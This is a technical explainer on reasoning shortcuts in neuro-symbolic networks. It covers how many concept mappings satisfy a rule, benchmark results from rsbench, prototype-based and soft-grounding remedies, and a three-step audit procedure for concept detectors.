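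In one example, four outputs should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The constraints require only that the outputs for 0 and 3 add up to 3, and that the outputs for 1 and 2 do as well. If each digit is used once, the output for 0 can take any of the four values, which determines the output for 3, and the remaining two values can be assigned to 1 and 2 in either order. This gives 4 × 2 = 8 mappings, seven of which are shortcuts that satisfy the constraints with the wrong digits.

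These shortcuts come from symmetries, which are swaps of concepts that leave every constraint satisfied. Examples are swapping 1 and 2, or "red light" and "pedestrian". Takemura and colleagues prove that if the intended mapping is unique, no swap of two concepts can produce another valid mapping. This holds when there are as many outputs as concepts and the intended mapping uses each concept once.

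Constraints that rule out every swap can still allow more than one mapping. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the output before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values breaks a constraint, but adding one to every value does not, so (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) are all valid. An auditor who tried only swaps would miss the last two. Takemura and colleagues leave open which general conditions guarantee a unique mapping, so for now auditors have to search for alternatives.

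The search can take a lot of computation. Deciding whether the intended mapping is unique is coNP-complete. An alternative mapping is easy to verify once found, but no known method can always prove quickly that none exists. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, like counting a network's regions.

Small tasks are manageable, though. Each search took less than a second on the eight tasks that Takemura and colleagues chose from rsbench, a test suite that Bortolotti and colleagues published in 2024. The suite contains adjustable tasks in arithmetic, visual logic and driving that are prone to shortcuts, and programs for checking whether a task has any. The table shows how many shortcuts the solver found when several outputs could share a concept, and when each concept had to be used exactly once.

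| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts, sharing allowed | Shortcuts, each concept used once |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| CLE4EVR (objects in scenes) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Kandinsky (coloured shapes) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA (real driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
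| SDD-OIA (synthetic driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

The last column is too optimistic for most networks, because ordinary training doesn't stop a detector from reading two different digits as the same one. The large counts in the last four rows may be too high, because Takemura and colleagues replaced the training set for those tasks with two to eight made-up examples, and a full training set might exclude many of the mappings.

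They also tried to remove the shortcuts automatically. Their program finds a shortcut, fixes the meaning of one output that the shortcut gets wrong, and repeats. The arithmetic tasks needed one or two fixes. BDD-OIA needed 21, one for every output, which amounts to specifying every concept by hand. The program failed on SDD-OIA, which is puzzling because fixing all 21 outputs should always leave a single mapping.

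Asking a person a few questions is sometimes enough to identify the mapping. In the example with eight mappings, each question about an output has four possible answers, so one question can't distinguish all eight, but two can. Learning that the first output means 0 leaves two mappings, and a question about either of the outputs for 1 and 2 decides between them.

### Adding tasks that share the concepts

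A second task can rule out mappings that fit the first. Suppose the car's detector must also lead to the right action under the emergency rule. It must now correctly report a red light with no pedestrian, because that is the only combination that means "stop" normally and "go" in an emergency. When there is a pedestrian, it must report one, but it may still be wrong about the light. This leaves 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 of the 27 mappings, all of which get pedestrians right.

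Takemura and Inoue found a similar effect in experiments with MNIST-Half that added sums to a single task. The networks learn the digits 0 to 4 from pairs of images labelled only with their sum. The original four sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A network can take a shortcut and still get these sums right by reading 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, or by reading them as 4, 1 and 2. The last three columns show how many digits each method read correctly.

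| Sums in training | Mappings that fit | Takemura and Inoue's method | NeurASP | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 3 | 41.1% | 41.1% | 19.1% |
| Plus 0 + 2 | 1 | 68.3% | 97.4% | 19.1% |
| Plus 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | 1 | 80.1% | 91.7% | 19.4% |
| Plus 0 + 2 and 0 + 4 | 1 | 81.8% | 99.4% | 23.2% |
| Plus all three | 1 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 27.1% |

A network that reads every 0 and 1 correctly and everything else wrongly, as both shortcuts do, would score about 41%. Once 0 + 2 is included, only the intended mapping fits the labels, but Takemura and Inoue's method needed two more sums to learn it reliably, and semantic loss never learned it. Since no wrong mapping fits the labels in the last four rows, the low scores there probably reflect failed training rather than shortcuts.

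### Labelling a few examples

The most direct remedy is to label some concepts, but labelling only a few may not be enough. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) compared several remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd, in which the training pairs contain two even or two odd digits. One remedy labelled every 4 and every 9, another required the network to rebuild the image from its concepts, and a third added an entropy term to the training objective. The table shows the F1 score averaged over all ten digits.

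| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Rebuilding the image | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy term | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Entropy term and labels | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Prototypes, Andolfi and Giunchiglia's own remedy, need just one labelled image per digit. The network turns each image into a point in a space with many dimensions, and the prototype of a concept is the average of its labelled points. The closer an image lies to a prototype, the more probable that concept is:

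probability of concept c = exp(−distance to c²) / sum of exp(−distance²) over all concepts

If an image has squared distances of 1 and 3 from two prototypes, the corresponding probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Because the probabilities depend on these distances, a rule penalty can change a concept's probability only by moving points relative to the prototypes, so an image that resembles the labelled 4 tends to remain a 4.

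Prototypes also helped networks with the CCN+ correction layer, which guarantees that outputs obey the rule. These networks had an F1 score for the digits of 0.01 without prototypes and 0.95 with them, so obeying the rule is little evidence that a network has learned the intended concepts.

On Kand-Logic, a task with coloured shapes, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's score from 0.25 to 0.94. But pretraining an ordinary detector on the labelled images and altered copies of them gave 0.91, so most of that gain came from the labels. Prototypes also need a labelled example of every concept. The score fell to 0.65 when one concept in each group was left unlabelled, and to 0.42 when two were.

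The method nearly solves the problem for digits but leaves most of it unsolved for real driving images. With 126 labelled images from BDD-OIA, the F1 score for the concepts rose from 0.08 to 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.15, though the network did merge fewer different concepts into one.

### Choosing among the combinations that fit

Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method still needs a differentiable penalty for each rule. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, replace the penalty with a list of solutions:

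1. Before training, list combinations of concepts that obey the rule. For two digits that add up to 10, these are the nine pairs from (1, 9) to (9, 1).
2. For each training example, score the combinations by how close the images lie to the matching prototypes.
3. Turn the scores into weights, and use the weighted combinations to calculate a target probability for each concept.
4. Train the network towards these targets.

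This is a form of soft symbol grounding because the method spreads weight over several combinations instead of picking one. An earlier version without prototypes chose among the combinations using the network's predictions, which are meaningless at the start of training. The table compares concept accuracy. The two methods that use prototypes had one labelled image per concept.

| Task | Soft grounding, no prototypes | Prototypes with semantic loss | Prototypes with soft grounding |
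|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 27.3% | 85.4% | 96.4% |
| 4 × 4 sudoku | 31.8% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Kand-Logic | – | 91.5% | 90.3% |

The Sudoku task, in which networks had to decide whether a board was valid, shows why labels matter. Renaming the digits never changes whether a board is valid, so all 24 ways of assigning the four digits are consistent with the rules. Without prototypes, soft grounding judged 75.8% of boards correctly but read fewer than a third of the digits correctly.

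The new method is about as accurate as the older prototypes on two of the tasks and halves the training time on sudoku. Its advantage on MNIST-EvenOdd is uncertain because the older method's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points. Prototypes with semantic loss had an F1 score of 0.98 on this task in Andolfi and Giunchiglia's tests, but averaged 0.83 in Galván-López and colleagues' tests because some runs still ended in shortcuts.

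In Galván-López and colleagues' sudoku experiments, the F1 score for boards fell from 88.5% to 32.0% without prototypes and to 2.7% with only one candidate combination per board, so the method evidently needs both prototypes and multiple combinations. These results don't support their claim that removing the prototypes does the most damage.

### Reporting which concepts are uncertain

If nobody can label the concepts, a model can at least show which ones the training labels don't determine. Takemura and colleagues describe BEARS, a 2024 method that does this with Bayesian estimation. One way to build such a model is to train several networks that all fit the labels but use different concepts, then average their predictions. For a picture of a pedestrian, one network might detect a pedestrian and another a red light, so the average gives each a probability of 0.5. This shows an auditor which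 concepts to label, although it doesn't correct them.

Averaging the networks' predictions for each concept separately can lose the relationship between concepts. In the exclusive-or task, suppose the digits are 0 and 1. Half of the networks classify them as (0, 1) and half as (1, 0), so the average probability of being 1 is 0.5 for each digit. If the model treats the digits as independent, the probability that they differ is also 0.5, although every network assigns it a probability of 1. The model therefore can't predict the label with certainty while leaving the digits uncertain. Takemura and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which van Krieken and others identify this independence assumption, which many neuro-symbolic systems make, as an obstacle to recognising shortcuts.

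### What an auditor can do

An auditor of the bank's two detectors can look for shortcuts in three steps.

1. **Count the mappings that fit.** The auditor gives a solver the rule and the combinations of concepts that occur in the training data, and asks for every mapping that produces the right labels. The bank's rule has the same form as the car's, so there are 27. If there were only one, a detector with the wrong concepts would also make wrong decisions, and ordinary accuracy tests could expose it.

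2. **Measure concept accuracy on a labelled sample.** The sample should contain cases on which the candidate mappings disagree. Suppose 90% of statements show neither problem, 4% show only high debt, 4% show only missed payments and 2% show both. Detectors with swapped concepts would each be right about 92% of a random sample, but wrong about every statement that shows exactly one problem. If the detectors instead confused only 10% of those statements, 29 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. The auditor should also record how many of the statements with high debt the detector recognises, because a detector that never fires complies vacuously.

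3. **Test on a task that separates the candidates.** The auditor changes the rule without retraining the detectors. If the bank stopped counting missed payments, applicants whose only problem was missed payments should now get loans. With swapped detectors, the bank would go on declining them and would lend to people with high debt instead. New combinations of familiar concepts can work as well. On MNIST-EvenOdd, Galván-López and colleagues tested the networks on pairs with one odd and one even digit, which never occurred in training. Soft grounding without prototypes got 5.1% of the sums right, compared with 93.0% for the version with prototypes.

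The bank has to repeat the last two steps whenever it retrains the detectors, because a new run can produce a different one of the 27 mappings.
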